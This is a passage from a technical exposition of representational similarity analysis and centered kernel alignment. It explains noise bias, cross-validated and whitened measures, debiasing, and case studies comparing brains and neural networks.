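The outer functions described so far treat every entry of a matrix as exact and independent of the others. But in a matrix estimated from brain recordings, noise makes the distances too large, and an error in one input's pattern affects every distance involving that input. Diedrichsen and colleagues analyzed both effects and proposed a correction for each. The correction for dependence is closely related to centered kernel alignment (CKA).

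### Noise makes inputs look farther apart

If two inputs evoke the same response in a brain region, their true distance is zero. But noise varies between measurements, so their recorded patterns differ and the estimated distance is above zero.

Noise also inflates the squared distance on average when the true distance is not zero. Suppose a voxel's true responses to two inputs differ by 3, and noise shifts the measured difference up or down by 2 with equal probability. The squared measured difference is 25 half the time and 1 the other half. It averages 13, which is the true value of 9 plus the noise variance of 4.

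Let d be the true squared Euclidean distance divided by the number of channels. If the analyst averages M independent runs before computing the distance, then

expected estimate = d + v/M

where v is the variance, in one channel and one run, of the noise in the difference between the two patterns. Averaging more runs shrinks the inflation but never removes it.

If v is the same for every pair of inputs, every squared distance rises by the same amount. This changes the cosine similarity between sets of squared distances, but not their Pearson or rank correlation. A Pearson correlation over unsquared distances can still change, because small distances grow more than large ones. For example, adding 4 to squared distances of 1 and 100 turns distances of 1 and 10 into 2.24 and 10.20. The order of the distances stays the same, which is one reason early work preferred rank correlation. *Inferring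 brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* (2016) describes rank correlation as the classical guard against such biases.

Neither correlation helps when the inflation differs between pairs. For inputs i and j, the noise variance of the difference is

v = σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2cᵢⱼ

where σᵢ² and σⱼ² are the noise variances of the two patterns and cᵢⱼ is their covariance. If an experimenter discards half the trials for one input, that input's noise variance doubles, and all its distances come out too large relative to the rest. If two inputs always follow each other closely in the scanner, they share some of the slow drift in the fMRI signal. Their covariance is then positive and their distance comes out too small relative to the rest.

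Diedrichsen and colleagues showed how this can favor one wrong model over another. They simulated noise-only recordings of four inputs, with a noise correlation of 0.15 between consecutive inputs, as could happen if the inputs always appeared in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. One model grouped input 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the other grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Neither was right, so each should have won half the time. With Pearson correlation on ordinary distances, the first model won 76.8% of the runs.

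The result follows from the formula for v. With a noise variance of 1 per input, v is 1.7 for neighbors and 2 for all other pairs. The two pairs that the first model groups together are both neighbors, while the two that the second model groups together are not. The expected inflation alone therefore has a Pearson correlation of 0.71 with the first model's distances and −0.71 with the second's. Spearman correlation gives the same values, so switching to ranks would not solve the problem.

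### Multiplying independent measurements

The inflation arises because squaring a noisy difference multiplies the noise by itself. Cross-validation avoids this by multiplying differences measured in separate runs. In the voxel example, the measured difference in each of two runs is either 5 or 1, so the product is 25, 5, 5 or 1 with equal probability. The average product is 9, the true squared difference.

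With M runs, the cross-validated estimate is the average of this product over all pairs of different runs:

d̃ = 1/(M(M − 1)) · Σₘ Σₙ≠ₘ δₘ · δₙ / D

Here δₘ is the difference between the two patterns in run m, and D is the number of channels. If the true distance is zero, the estimates scatter around zero and are often negative. These negative values have to stay in the matrix, even though a true distance can't be negative, because replacing them with zero would bring back the upward bias.

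When Diedrichsen and colleagues compared the two category models on cross-validated distances, each won exactly 50% of the pure-noise runs.

The correction has a cost in variance, since it discards the products of each run with itself. For normally distributed noise that is independent across channels, the variances of the two estimates are

ordinary: (2v²/M² + 4vd/M) / D

cross-validated: (2v²/(M(M − 1)) + 4vd/M) / D

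The first term comes from noise multiplied by noise and the second from noise multiplied by the true difference. Only the first term grows, by a factor of M/(M − 1), so it doubles with two runs but is only 14% larger with eight. Dividing the same amount of data into many independent runs is therefore better than dividing it into two.

This drawback affects which model is selected. In further simulations, Diedrichsen and colleagues generated data from each category model in turn, again with correlated noise. Pearson correlation on ordinary distances identified the right model 65.1% of the time, however many runs they divided the data into. Cosine similarity on cross-validated distances was less accurate with two runs and more accurate with more than two. When the noise was independent across inputs, Pearson on ordinary distances was always more accurate, although its lead shrank as the number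 of runs grew. Cross-validation therefore protects against unequal noise, but an analyst who knows the noise is equal can sometimes do without it.

Neuroscientists usually combine cross-validation with the Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for noise that voxels share. They call the result the crossnobis estimator, and *Representational models* rates it above other dissimilarity measures for reliability and interpretability.

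Cross-validation changes nothing for a trained network in its normal test mode, because the product of two identical runs is the ordinary squared distance. It becomes useful if the network is random, for example when dropout, which switches off random units, is left on.

### What a true zero adds

Removing the inflation also makes zero meaningful, because an average estimate of zero now implies that the region responds identically to both inputs. Some models can only be told apart with this information.

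For four inputs in two categories, suppose model A predicts squared distances of 1 within a category and 2 between categories, while model B predicts 1 and 4. The models disagree about how strongly the region separates the categories, but model B's predictions are an increasing linear function of model A's, so any set of measured distances has the same Pearson correlation with both. In a simulation of this kind by Diedrichsen and colleagues, choosing between models by correlation was no better than chance.

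Cosine similarity can distinguish the two models because it depends on ratios. If model B is true and the estimates are unbiased, model B has a cosine of 1 and model A has 0.986. But if noise adds 2 to every squared distance, the measured values become 3 and 6. Their ratio is the one model A predicts, so model A now has a cosine of 1 and model B has 0.986. For noisy data, the appropriate outer function therefore depends on how the analyst estimated the distances. Pearson correlation suits ordinary distances with equal noise, and cosine similarity suits cross-validated distances.

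### Distances that share an input

If noise pushes the measured pattern for input 1 away from the others, its distances to inputs 2 and 3 both rise.

This effect is easy to calculate when all the true distances are zero and the noise is independent with equal variance σ². In any one channel, the differences e₁ − e₂ and e₁ − e₃ each have variance 2σ². Their covariance is σ² because they share only e₁, so their correlation is 0.5. If the noise is normal with mean zero, the correlation between the squared differences is the square of this, or 0.25. Distances with no input in common, such as 1 to 2 and 3 to 4, are uncorrelated.

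A correlation of 0.25 may seem too small to matter, especially with many inputs, since most pairs of distances then have no input in common. But these small correlations add up. The correlations among all N(N − 1)/2 distances form a matrix V, with 1 on its diagonal, 0.25 where two pairs share an input and 0 elsewhere. V divides the variation among the distances into three parts:

| Part of the distance list | Number of directions | Relative noise variance | With 40 inputs |
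|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average of the distances | 1 | N | 40 |
| How far each input lies from the others on average | N − 1 | N/2 | 20 |
| What is specific to particular pairs | N(N − 3)/2 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary cosine similarity weights all these directions equally, even though noise disturbs the overall average 40 times as much as a pair-specific detail. Pearson correlation removes the average but still gives too much weight to the second part.

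Whitening corrects the weights. Earlier, whitening meant equalizing the noise across units. Here it equalizes the noise across the entries of the distance list, so it belongs to the outer function:

score = dᵀV⁻¹d′ / √(dᵀV⁻¹d · d′ᵀV⁻¹d′)

The lists d and d′ contain the two systems' squared distances, and V⁻¹ divides each component by its noise variance. When the distances are cross-validated, Diedrichsen and colleagues call the score the whitened unbiased cosine. If the noise is unequal, the analyst can build V from an estimate of the noise covariance instead of using the entries 1, 0.25 and 0.

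V also depends on the true distances, because larger distances have noisier estimates. Diedrichsen and colleagues ignore this and compute V as if all true distances were zero, which avoids a slow iterative calculation. Their simulations suggest that this simplification makes little difference.

A whitened cosine is often close to 1 even for poor models, because it keeps some of the average distance. It is zero only if a model predicts zero distance for every pair that really differs. Diedrichsen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each model with a null model in which all inputs are equally far apart.

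### Which functions find the right model

To measure the benefit of whitening, Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated data for three published fMRI designs, two with finger movements (5 and 31) and one with 96 pictures. For the pictures, the candidate models were the layers of an image network. They generated 3,000 data sets for each model and signal strength, then counted how often each method chose the model that had produced the data. Whitening clearly improved both Pearson and cosine. In many cases, the whitened versions did nearly as well as a likelihood-ratio test, which is the best possible method when signal and noise are normally distributed, as they were here.

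The advantage of whitening grew with the number of inputs. The researchers relabeled simulated data for 5 inputs in 32 runs as 10 inputs in 16 runs, then 20 in 8 and 40 in 4. Whitening helped more each time, although the data had not changed. Whitening makes no difference when two models differ only in directions that are equally noisy, as the two category models for four inputs do.

Diedrichsen and colleagues concluded that whitened measures never perform worse than ordinary ones. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* later found exceptions in real data. Its test used recordings from six visual areas in mice viewing 118 natural scenes. The researchers drew small samples from one area and checked how clearly each outer function separated that area's matrix from those of the other five. Whitened functions did better on average, but ordinary ones did slightly better for some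 areas. Cosine was better for some areas and Pearson for others.

The evidence about inner functions is more consistent. According to the same paper, Walther and colleagues compared measures in 2016 and found the crossnobis estimator the most reliable for data like fMRI. Continuous cross-validated measures were also more sensitive than the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell two inputs apart, since accuracy depends only on whether each guess was right. In the mouse data, dividing each cell's response by its noise level worked better than no correction, and using the full noise covariance worked slightly better still. A full covariance matrix has so many entries that analysts usually have to shrink its estimate toward a simpler matrix.

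All these tests score a function on how well it identifies the source of noisy data. They are therefore little help in choosing a function to compare two noise-free networks, where the difficulty is deciding which differences matter.

### From whitened distances to CKA

CKA became popular in machine learning after Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed it for comparing networks in 2019. Its linear version uses dot products instead of distances. The analyst subtracts each unit's mean over the inputs, then computes the N by N matrix G of dot products between the centered patterns. With G′ for the second system,

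CKA = Σᵢⱼ GᵢⱼG′ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ G′ᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine similarity between the two full matrices, including their diagonals. Its numerator is, up to a constant factor, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence. Statisticians have long known linear CKA as the RV coefficient.

Diedrichsen and colleagues proved that linear CKA equals the whitened cosine similarity between ordinary squared Euclidean distances when V is computed assuming equal and independent noise.

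1. Each squared distance combines four entries of G: dᵢⱼ = Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − Gᵢⱼ − Gⱼᵢ. With the entries of G written as one long list g, this becomes d = Tg. Each row of the matrix T belongs to one pair of inputs and contains two 1s, two −1s and otherwise zeros.
2. Now multiply T by its transpose. A row times itself gives 4. The rows for two pairs that share an input overlap only at that input's diagonal entry, which gives 1, and rows for pairs with no shared input give 0. So TTᵀ = 4V, with the same pattern of 1, 0.25 and 0 that noise produces.
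3. Because of the centering, every row of G sums to zero. A symmetric matrix with this property has N(N − 1)/2 free entries, exactly as many as there are distances. No information is lost between G and d, and the step can be reversed: g = Tᵀ(TTᵀ)⁻¹d.
4. The dot product of the two systems' lists is therefore gᵀg′ = dᵀ(TTᵀ)⁻¹d′ = dᵀV⁻¹d′/4. The same factor of 1/4 appears above and below the line in CKA, so it cancels and leaves the whitened cosine.

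CKA is thus the case of RSA that uses squared Euclidean distance as the inner function and a whitened cosine as the outer one.

Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, reached the same conclusion without reference to noise. Williams starts with the full matrix of squared distances, subtracts the row mean and column mean from each entry, and adds back the overall mean. This removes Gᵢᵢ, which is constant along each row, and Gⱼⱼ, which is constant down each column, leaving −2G. The cosine between two distance matrices centered in this way is therefore CKA.

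Two examples show how the outer function changes the score when the inner function is squared Euclidean distance. The first uses systems A and B from the worked example, with activations 0, 1, 3, 7 in A and 0, 1, 3, 20 in B. The second uses three inputs, with activations 1, −1, 0 in one system and 1, 1, −2 in the other.

| Outer function | Systems A and B | Three-input example |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.959 | 0.333 |
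| Whitened cosine, equal to linear CKA | 0.923 | 0 |
| Pearson | 0.915 | −1 |

With one unit per system, linear CKA is the squared Pearson correlation between the activations, which is zero in the second example. In general, its numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between every unit in one system and every unit in the other. CKA is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if no unit in one system is linearly correlated with any unit in the other. The Pearson score of −1 instead reflects that the pair farthest apart in the first system is the closest pair in the second.

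A shorter version of Williams's paper, *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (2025), gives a three-input example with the same cosine and CKA. It adds that no arrangement of three points in a plane has an uncentered cosine below one third. Williams sees this as an argument for centering, since maximally different systems should arguably score zero, but leaves the general question open.

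### What CKA settles and RSA leaves open

The term "linear CKA" specifies the inner function, the centering and the outer function. Researchers who report RSA have to state each of these separately, including whether they squared the distances and which mean they subtracted.

The equivalence does not extend to the most familiar form of RSA, which compares correlation distances using Spearman correlation, because no choice of kernel turns CKA into a rank-based score. Williams sets rank-based scores aside as hard to analyze mathematically. The equivalence does hold for correlation distance with a different comparison, since CKA on patterns that each have mean zero and length 1 is a whitened cosine on correlation distances.

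When CKA uses another kernel, the equivalence holds for the distances that kernel implies. For a Gaussian kernel k, the implied squared distance is 2 − 2k, which grows with the Euclidean distance at first and then levels off. Williams points out that this resembles topological RSA, a 2024 proposal by Lin and Kriegeskorte that flattens large distances so that the score depends more on which inputs are neighbors. Researchers must still choose the kernel's width, a choice that linear CKA doesn't require.

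The statistical argument for whitening does not apply when comparing two networks without noise, but CKA still uses the same weights. It gives little weight to the overall average distance and to inputs that lie far from all the others, and more to structure specific to particular pairs of inputs. This may be a sensible definition of similarity, but it needs a separate justification.

### High scores for unrelated systems

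A distance matrix has only zeros on its diagonal, but the diagonal of G contains the squared length of each centered pattern. These values are never negative, so they raise the CKA of two systems, however little the systems have in common.

The effect is strongest when there are more units than inputs. In a space with many dimensions, random patterns are almost at right angles to one another and have almost equal lengths. All inputs are then nearly the same distance apart in both systems, and the two matrices look alike. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an approximation for the score of two unrelated random matrices, which can be written as

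CKA ≈ √( D/(D + N + 1) · D′/(D′ + N + 1) )

For random layers of 512 and 2,048 units, it gives these values:

| Inputs | Approximate CKA of unrelated layers |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 |

A CKA of 0.9 between two layers may therefore be strong evidence of similarity or almost none, depending on the number of inputs. Real activations are less spread out than random ones, so their baseline CKA is usually lower but still above zero.

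The standard remedy is debiased CKA, which sets the diagonal of the uncentered dot-product matrix to zero. It then adjusts each off-diagonal entry by subtracting its row sum and column sum, each divided by N − 2, and adding the sum of all entries divided by (N − 1)(N − 2). Unlike cross-validation, this does not require repeated measurements. Debiased scores are about zero for unrelated systems and can be negative.

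Murphy and colleagues tested both versions on brain data. They compared two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with fMRI responses to 720 pictures and magnetoencephalography (MEG) responses to 1,854 pictures. MEG records magnetic fields outside the head. As controls, they replaced the brain data with random numbers or shuffled the pictures so that the network's response to one picture was paired with the brain's response to another.

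Ordinary CKA gave high scores even to random numbers. Correctly ordered fMRI data scored only slightly higher than shuffled fMRI data, and MEG data scored the same in either order. Debiased CKA was small but positive for correctly ordered fMRI data, and zero for correctly ordered MEG data, shuffled data and random numbers. Only the debiased scores showed the pattern known from earlier work, in which early visual areas match early layers and later areas match later layers.

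Brain regions also differ in size, which makes ordinary CKA scores hard to compare across them. In these data, the primary visual cortex had 997 voxels on average and the left fusiform face area had 112. With 720 pictures and a layer of 100,000 units, the approximation gives unrelated random data a score of 0.76 for the larger region and 0.37 for the smaller one, so a researcher could mistake an effect of region size for a difference in how well the layer matches each region.

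Debiasing is now a common precaution. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), for example, checked its RSA results with a debiased CKA estimator.

### The input-shuffling test

Murphy and colleagues' shuffled control uses the same idea as the standard significance test for RSA, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues applied to the human and monkey matrices. Each shuffle moves an input's whole row and column together, which preserves the dependence between distances that share an input. The p-value is the share of random orders that score at least as high as the true order.

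The average score over all shuffles is as informative as the p-value. For Pearson correlation it is exactly zero. For linear CKA it is

average shuffled CKA = √(k · k′) / (N − 1)

where k is the system's effective number of dimensions, (Σλ)²/Σλ², computed from the eigenvalues λ of G. These are proportional to the variance along each principal direction of the activations. If one direction carries all the variance, k is 1. If the variance is spread evenly over ten, k is 10. Systems A and B have one dimension each and four inputs, so their CKA of 0.923 compares with a shuffled average of 0.333.

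This formula explains why Murphy and colleagues found that ordinary CKA stayed high for shuffled brain data. The baseline depends only on the number of dimensions, which shuffling the inputs doesn't change. They suggested that CKA was responding to a general structure that all fMRI responses share, but no such structure is needed to explain the result.

A significant result on a shuffling test is weak evidence for any particular model, because it shows only that the two systems share some information about the inputs. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* notes that matrix correlations tend to be positive even for very different representations, because physically similar pictures tend to get similar responses across systems. A model therefore needs to be compared with other models as well as with chance.

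The shuffling test also doesn't show whether a result would hold for new inputs, so the same paper uses a bootstrap for that. The bootstrap repeatedly draws inputs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recomputes the scores. It leaves out the distance between an input and its own copy, because every model would predict that zero correctly. In a simulation with two equally good models and 40 subjects, tests that allowed for variation between subjects but not between inputs wrongly found a difference in up to 60% of cases. More subjects made the problem worse. The same could happen in a study that trains many copies of two networks but tests them all on one small set of pictures.

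### Too few recorded units

Recording only a few of a system's units makes CKA too low, which is the opposite of the effect of having more units than inputs. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) showed this in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*. A small random sample of neurons gives a noisy version of the full population's matrix G. In the numerator of CKA, this noise averages out because it is unrelated to the other system. In the denominator, the sampled matrix is multiplied by itself, so the noise makes the denominator larger and lowers the score.

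They confirmed this with simulated populations that had identical geometries, so the true CKA was 1. With about 20 sampled neurons, the measured CKA was far lower. They found the same effect in ResNet18. When they randomly mixed a layer's units into a small number of channels, the CKA between those channels and the full layer fell as the number of channels decreased. A researcher who keeps only some of a layer's units to save memory should therefore expect lower scores.

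Small samples can also reverse the ranking of models. Kang and colleagues constructed one model that matched a simulated brain on its three strongest patterns of variation across inputs, and another that matched it on the next three. The second model was more similar to the full population, but the first scored higher with 30 neurons and 200 inputs because weaker patterns are harder to recover from few neurons. They used canonical correlation analysis, which gives strong and weak patterns equal weight. CKA gives weak patterns less weight, so it should be less prone to such reversals.

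Their correction assumes that the strength of successive patterns declines according to a power law, estimates the rate of decline, and uses that rate to calculate how much sampling has blurred each pattern. In the simulation with identical populations, it brought the score back close to 1. They also applied it to 20 of 103 recorded neurons from V2, an early visual area in monkeys. The correction raised the scores of every model and changed how some models ranked in similarity to the brain. The true scores for these recordings are unknown, and the result depends on how well the power law describes the data.

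CKA is too high for random data and too low for small samples of neurons, but these two errors are measured against different true values. Kang and colleagues take the inputs as fixed and ask what the score would be if they could record every neuron. For random responses, that score approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows, because all inputs become equally far apart in both systems. Murphy and colleagues ask whether two systems respond to pictures in related ways, and for random responses the answer is no. Debiasing suits the second question but does not replace a correction for missing neurons.

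### The noise ceiling

Analysts usually report the noise ceiling, the score we would expect the true model to get, as a range. The ceiling is below 1 because the data are noisy and people differ from one another.

For the upper end, the analyst finds the single matrix that agrees best with all the subjects' matrices and averages its scores across subjects. No model can score higher, and the true model would normally score a little lower, because this matrix is fitted to the noise in the same data. For the lower end, the analyst builds the best matrix from all subjects but one, scores it on the subject left out, and repeats this for each subject. The resulting scores are usually below the true model's because each matrix comes from limited, noisy data.

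*Top-down modulation of visual action perception* (2025), an fMRI study of people watching actions, shows why the range is useful. A model based on the participants' task correlated with the right premotor cortex at a Kendall's tau of 0.24. This was within the noise ceiling of 0.23 to 0.31, so the data gave no grounds for rejecting the model despite the low correlation. The model could still be wrong, because noisy data have a low ceiling that a rough model can reach easily. A better experiment might raise the ceiling and reveal the model's faults.

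Two fixed networks have no noise ceiling in this sense, because their activations are exact. But networks of the same design trained from different random starts differ from one another, much as people do. A researcher can therefore train ten copies of a network and treat them as subjects. The ceiling is then the best match that any one matrix could achieve with the whole group. A score of 0.7 between two designs is close to the agreement between copies of the same design if those copies agree at 0.75, but well below it if they agree at 0.98.

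## How much the choices change conclusions in practice

Changing the inner or outer similarity function almost always changes an RSA score, but whether it changes a conclusion depends on what the conclusion is. Suppose networks A and B learned from labeled pictures, network C did not, and their RSA scores against a brain region are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.20. The researcher concludes that labels make networks more brain-like. A different outer function might give 0.45, 0.40 and 0.10, which changes every score but not the ranking. If it gave 0.40, 0.45 and 0.10, the ranking of A and B would reverse, but the conclusion about labels would still hold. That conclusion would be in doubt only if C scored about as high as A and B.

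The choice of similarity functions can affect both how systems rank and whether a particular difference between them is significant. Studies of these choices often examine only one of these effects, but two measures can rank systems almost identically and still disagree on whether a particular difference is significant.

### Vowels as a known arrangement

Researchers can show that a choice makes a conclusion wrong, rather than just different, only if they know in advance how the inputs should be arranged. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* uses vowels for this purpose. The sound of a vowel depends largely on two resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, which track the tongue's height and how far back it lies. Phoneticians have used formants since the 1950s to place vowels on a two-dimensional map. Standard signal processing recovers the formants from a recording, so the distances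 on the map don't depend on the models being compared.

The researchers used recordings of people reading aloud in fifteen languages, which have between 5 and 28 vowel categories. They averaged each system's activations over the occurrences of a vowel, giving one row per vowel. The inner function was cosine distance for the systems and Euclidean distance for the acoustic map, and the outer function was Spearman correlation. They tested 27 representations:

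| Kind of representation | Number | Median score against the map |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained speech and audio models | 8 | 0.900 |
| Spectral features, computed without learning | 3 | 0.854 |
| Neural audio codecs, which compress sound | 4 | 0.842 |
| Four formant measurements | 1 | 0.757 |
| Speech networks with random weights | 9 | 0.502 |
| An image model given pictures of the sound, at two frame rates | 2 | 0.330 |

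The main hypothesis was that pre-trained models recover the vowel map better than spectral features do. The evidence is the 0.047 gap between the first two rows.

The researchers repeated the comparison with linear CKA and with Procrustes analysis, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. To make the gaps comparable, they expressed each as a share of the range between the median random network and a perfect match:

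| Measure | Gap | Range | Gap as share of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.047 | 0.498 | 9.4% |
| Linear CKA | 0.029 | 0.333 | 8.7% |
| Procrustes | 0.012 | 0.174 | 6.7% |

The raw gap is four times as large under RSA as under Procrustes, mostly because RSA's scale is wider. All three measures support the hypothesis.

They agree less well on how the individual representations rank. The table gives the rank correlation between the orderings that each pair of measures produces, first for all 27 representations and then for the 16 that remain without the random networks and the image model:

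| Measures compared | All 27 | The 16 | The 16, English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and CKA | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.856 |
| RSA and Procrustes | 0.967 | 0.909 | 0.635 |
| CKA and Procrustes | 0.944 | 0.779 | 0.785 |

The figures for all 27 representations exaggerate how well the measures agree, because almost any measure will rank an untrained network below a trained one. If two measures always placed the 11 controls below the other 16 but ordered the representations within each group at random, their rankings would still correlate at about 0.73 on average. Researchers usually want to compare trained models with one another, so the columns for the 16 are more relevant.

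### Switching the distance

Replacing Euclidean with cosine distance for the acoustic map raised the main gap by a factor of 1.77, from 0.047 to about 0.083. The effect varied so much between languages that its 95% interval runs from −5.4% to 16.5% of the RSA range. Because this interval includes zero, the study does not establish whether the switch would favor pre-trained models in other languages.

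This change isn't surprising. The researchers had standardized the formants within each language, which puts the origin of the map at its center. Cosine distance then compares only the vowels' directions from the center. A central vowel and an extreme one in the same direction have a cosine distance of zero, although they sound quite different.

The ranking of the 27 representations hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two versions. The ranking of the fifteen languages by their typical score changed much more, with a correlation of 0.43 and an interval that includes zero. A finding that speech models represent vowels better in one language than in another may therefore depend mainly on which distance is used.

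A narrower hypothesis was even more sensitive. The researchers asked whether RSA and CKA scores change at different rates as the number of vowel categories grows. They tested this in five settings, which differed in how many dimensions they kept and whether they included small vowel inventories:

| Dimensions kept | Inventories | Significant difference with Euclidean distance? | With cosine distance? |
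|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | No | Yes |
| 2 | 11 or more vowels | No | Yes |
| 4 | All | No | No |
| 4 | 11 or more vowels | Yes | No |
| 10 | 11 or more vowels | Yes | No |

The conclusion changes in four of the five settings, and in both directions. Only the RSA results change, because linear CKA has no distance for the researcher to choose. The differences in slope are at most 0.014, so a modest shift can change whether one is significant.

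### Choosing the vowels

The choice of which vowels to compare, made before either similarity function is applied, had the largest effect in the study. The data set has 28 English vowel categories, so the researchers could draw 500 random subsets of a given size. For each subset, they computed the gap between one pre-trained speech model and one set of spectral features.

| Vowels in the subset | Average gap | Standard deviation between subsets |
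|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 15 | 0.058 | 0.037 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |

The number of vowels made almost no difference to the average gap. But two analysts who each picked five vowels at random would report gaps that differ by 0.146 on average, when the gap they are trying to measure is 0.0545. If the gaps were normally distributed, about a third of such analysts would conclude that the spectral features are better, compared with fewer than one in a hundred analysts who picked 20 vowels.

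Random subsets may be unrealistic because they can contain five nearly identical vowels, which nobody would choose to study. The researchers kept only the subsets whose vowels were about as spread out as those of the fifteen real languages. This reduced the standard deviation for five-vowel subsets by only 22%. Four summary statistics of how well a subset covers the map explained about 10% of the variation in the gap, so a reader would need the list of vowels to judge a result.

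Merging vowels can also change how representations compare. When the researchers merged the 28 English categories into 12, every score rose, but the six weakest representations gained 0.123 on average and the six strongest only 0.028. A strong speech model still scored higher than its untrained versions, but its advantage fell from 0.317 to 0.224.

The researchers also varied several other decisions and measured how far each moved the gap between pre-trained models and spectral features, as a share of the RSA range:

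| Decision | Shift in the gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Which 14 English vowels to compare | 10.7% | 9.5% to 12.1% |
| Whether to discard vowels shorter than 100 milliseconds | 8.6% | −4.1% to 21.1% |
| Whether to merge 28 English vowels into 12 | 8.3% | −7.9% to 16.6% |
| Euclidean or cosine distance for the map | 7.2% | −5.4% to 16.5% |
| Best layer of each model or a fixed relative depth | −4.9% | −12.0% to −0.8% |
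| Reduction to 2 or 10 dimensions | −4.2% | −18.5% to 8.5% |
| Mean or median over occurrences of a vowel | 0.8% | −2.5% to 4.0% |

The paper's title claims more than this table supports. The estimate for the choice of vowels is the largest, but with 14 vowels it is only 1.5 times the estimate for the distance. Its interval is narrow partly because it reflects repeated draws within English, while most of the others reflect differences between languages. The researchers warn against comparing the intervals. With 14 vowels, the choice of vowels changed the ranking of the 16 representations less than switching from RSA to Procrustes did (correlations of 0.84 and 0.64, both for English). It had a clearly larger effect than the switch only with five vowels, where the correlation was 0.31. Five is a realistic number, since Spanish has five in this data set.

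The researchers list further limits. The effect sizes apply only to vowels, and two of the main results rest on English alone. The acoustic map is itself measured, so a consistent error in tracking formants would go unnoticed. They did not vary how they normalized the activations. They also used Spearman correlation as the outer function throughout, so their RSA results cover the inner function and the inputs but not the outer function.

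### When the outer function may matter little

With varied inputs, the choice between Pearson and Spearman correlation may make little difference. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* is a likely example. The study used fMRI recordings of eight people viewing thousands of photographs of natural scenes. It divided the cortex into 360 regions and computed a dissimilarity matrix for each region in each person. It then compared the matrices across people by Pearson correlation to map where in the cortex different people represent scenes alike.

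There is a simple reason to expect a similar map from Spearman correlation. If the distances in two matrices have a joint normal distribution with Pearson correlation r, their Spearman correlation is

ρ = (6/π) · arcsin(r/2)

This gives 0.096 for a Pearson correlation of 0.1 and 0.483 for a correlation of 0.5. Spearman is about 96% of Pearson throughout, so switching to Spearman lowers all the values slightly without changing the pattern across the cortex. Distances between varied natural photographs may come fairly close to this condition. The condition fails when distances fall into two separate clumps, as in the earlier example of two networks that share only a division into 100 classes, where Pearson was 0.70 and Spearman was 0.03.

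The comparison between regions is also easy, because representations in early visual cortex are very similar across people and those in prefrontal regions are only weakly similar. Any reasonable outer function should detect a difference that large. As with the 27 representations of vowels, outer functions could produce the same overall pattern and still disagree about close cases.

Broad conclusions can hold even when the method changes. In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) compared 19 trained audio networks with fMRI responses to 165 short natural sounds, using both RSA and linear regression from network activations to voxels. Under both methods, most networks matched auditory cortex better than a standard model built from sound filters, and deeper layers better matched regions beyond the primary auditory cortex.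 The results also held in two separate groups of participants.

### Networks that differ only in their random start

Researchers usually compare two designs using one trained copy of each, on the assumption that another copy would give a similar matrix. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020), Johannes Mehrer and colleagues tested this assumption by training copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random initial weights. The copies classified pictures about equally well, but RSA showed that they differed substantially from each other in their middle and later layers.

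Mehrer and colleagues tried several distances as the inner function, and substantial differences between copies of a network remained. The relations between categories were largely the same across copies, but the arrangement of individual pictures within each category differed. Averaging the pictures in each category would therefore hide most of the differences. The researchers recommended training several copies of a network and treating them like a group of experimental subjects.

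For *ReSi*, Klabunde and colleagues trained ten copies of each network with different random seeds, then tested whether pairs with less similar representations also made less similar predictions. In their published examples, the correlation between RSA scores and differences in predictions was 0.63 for a network that classifies nodes in a graph and 0.44 for the language model BERT, but only 0.12, and not significant, for the image classifier ResNet18. Two copies of an image network can apparently differ in their RSA matrices in ways that have little to do with their predictions.

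The amount of training data may also determine how far copies differ. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, studied networks that learned the same task from independent, noisy samples. This is a larger difference than a new random seed, and their measure of alignment compares nearest neighbors instead of whole matrices. For a simple linear network, they derived the correlation between what two copies learn:

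ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1

ρ = α · SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1

Here SNR is the strength of the signal relative to the noise, and α is the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. With an SNR of 10 and 200 input dimensions, the correlation is 0.42 for 100 examples, zero for 200, 0.50 for 220 and 0.91 for 400. More data can make the copies less alike before it makes them more alike. The correlation is lowest when the network has just enough freedom to fit its training data exactly, including the noise. Umar and Laio found the same dip in nonlinear networks and on real data.

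The alignment between copies also didn't always follow their accuracy on new data. Good performance is therefore no substitute for checking a second copy.

### RSA among 24 measures

The *ReSi* benchmark puts each measure through six tests, each with an assumed right answer. Two check whether similarity scores track differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can tell apart groups of networks trained on randomized labels, on inputs with a feature that gives away the label, or on altered inputs. The last checks whether neighboring layers are more alike than distant ones. Klabunde and colleagues ran the tests on 14 network designs and seven data sets of graphs, text and images.

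RSA was tested with Pearson correlation as the inner function and Spearman correlation as the outer one, as in the 2008 paper. Neither this form of RSA nor any other measure stood out overall, because the rankings varied greatly between tests and kinds of data. CKA, for example, came first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. RSA was the best choice for one purpose, tracking differences in the predictions of graph networks.

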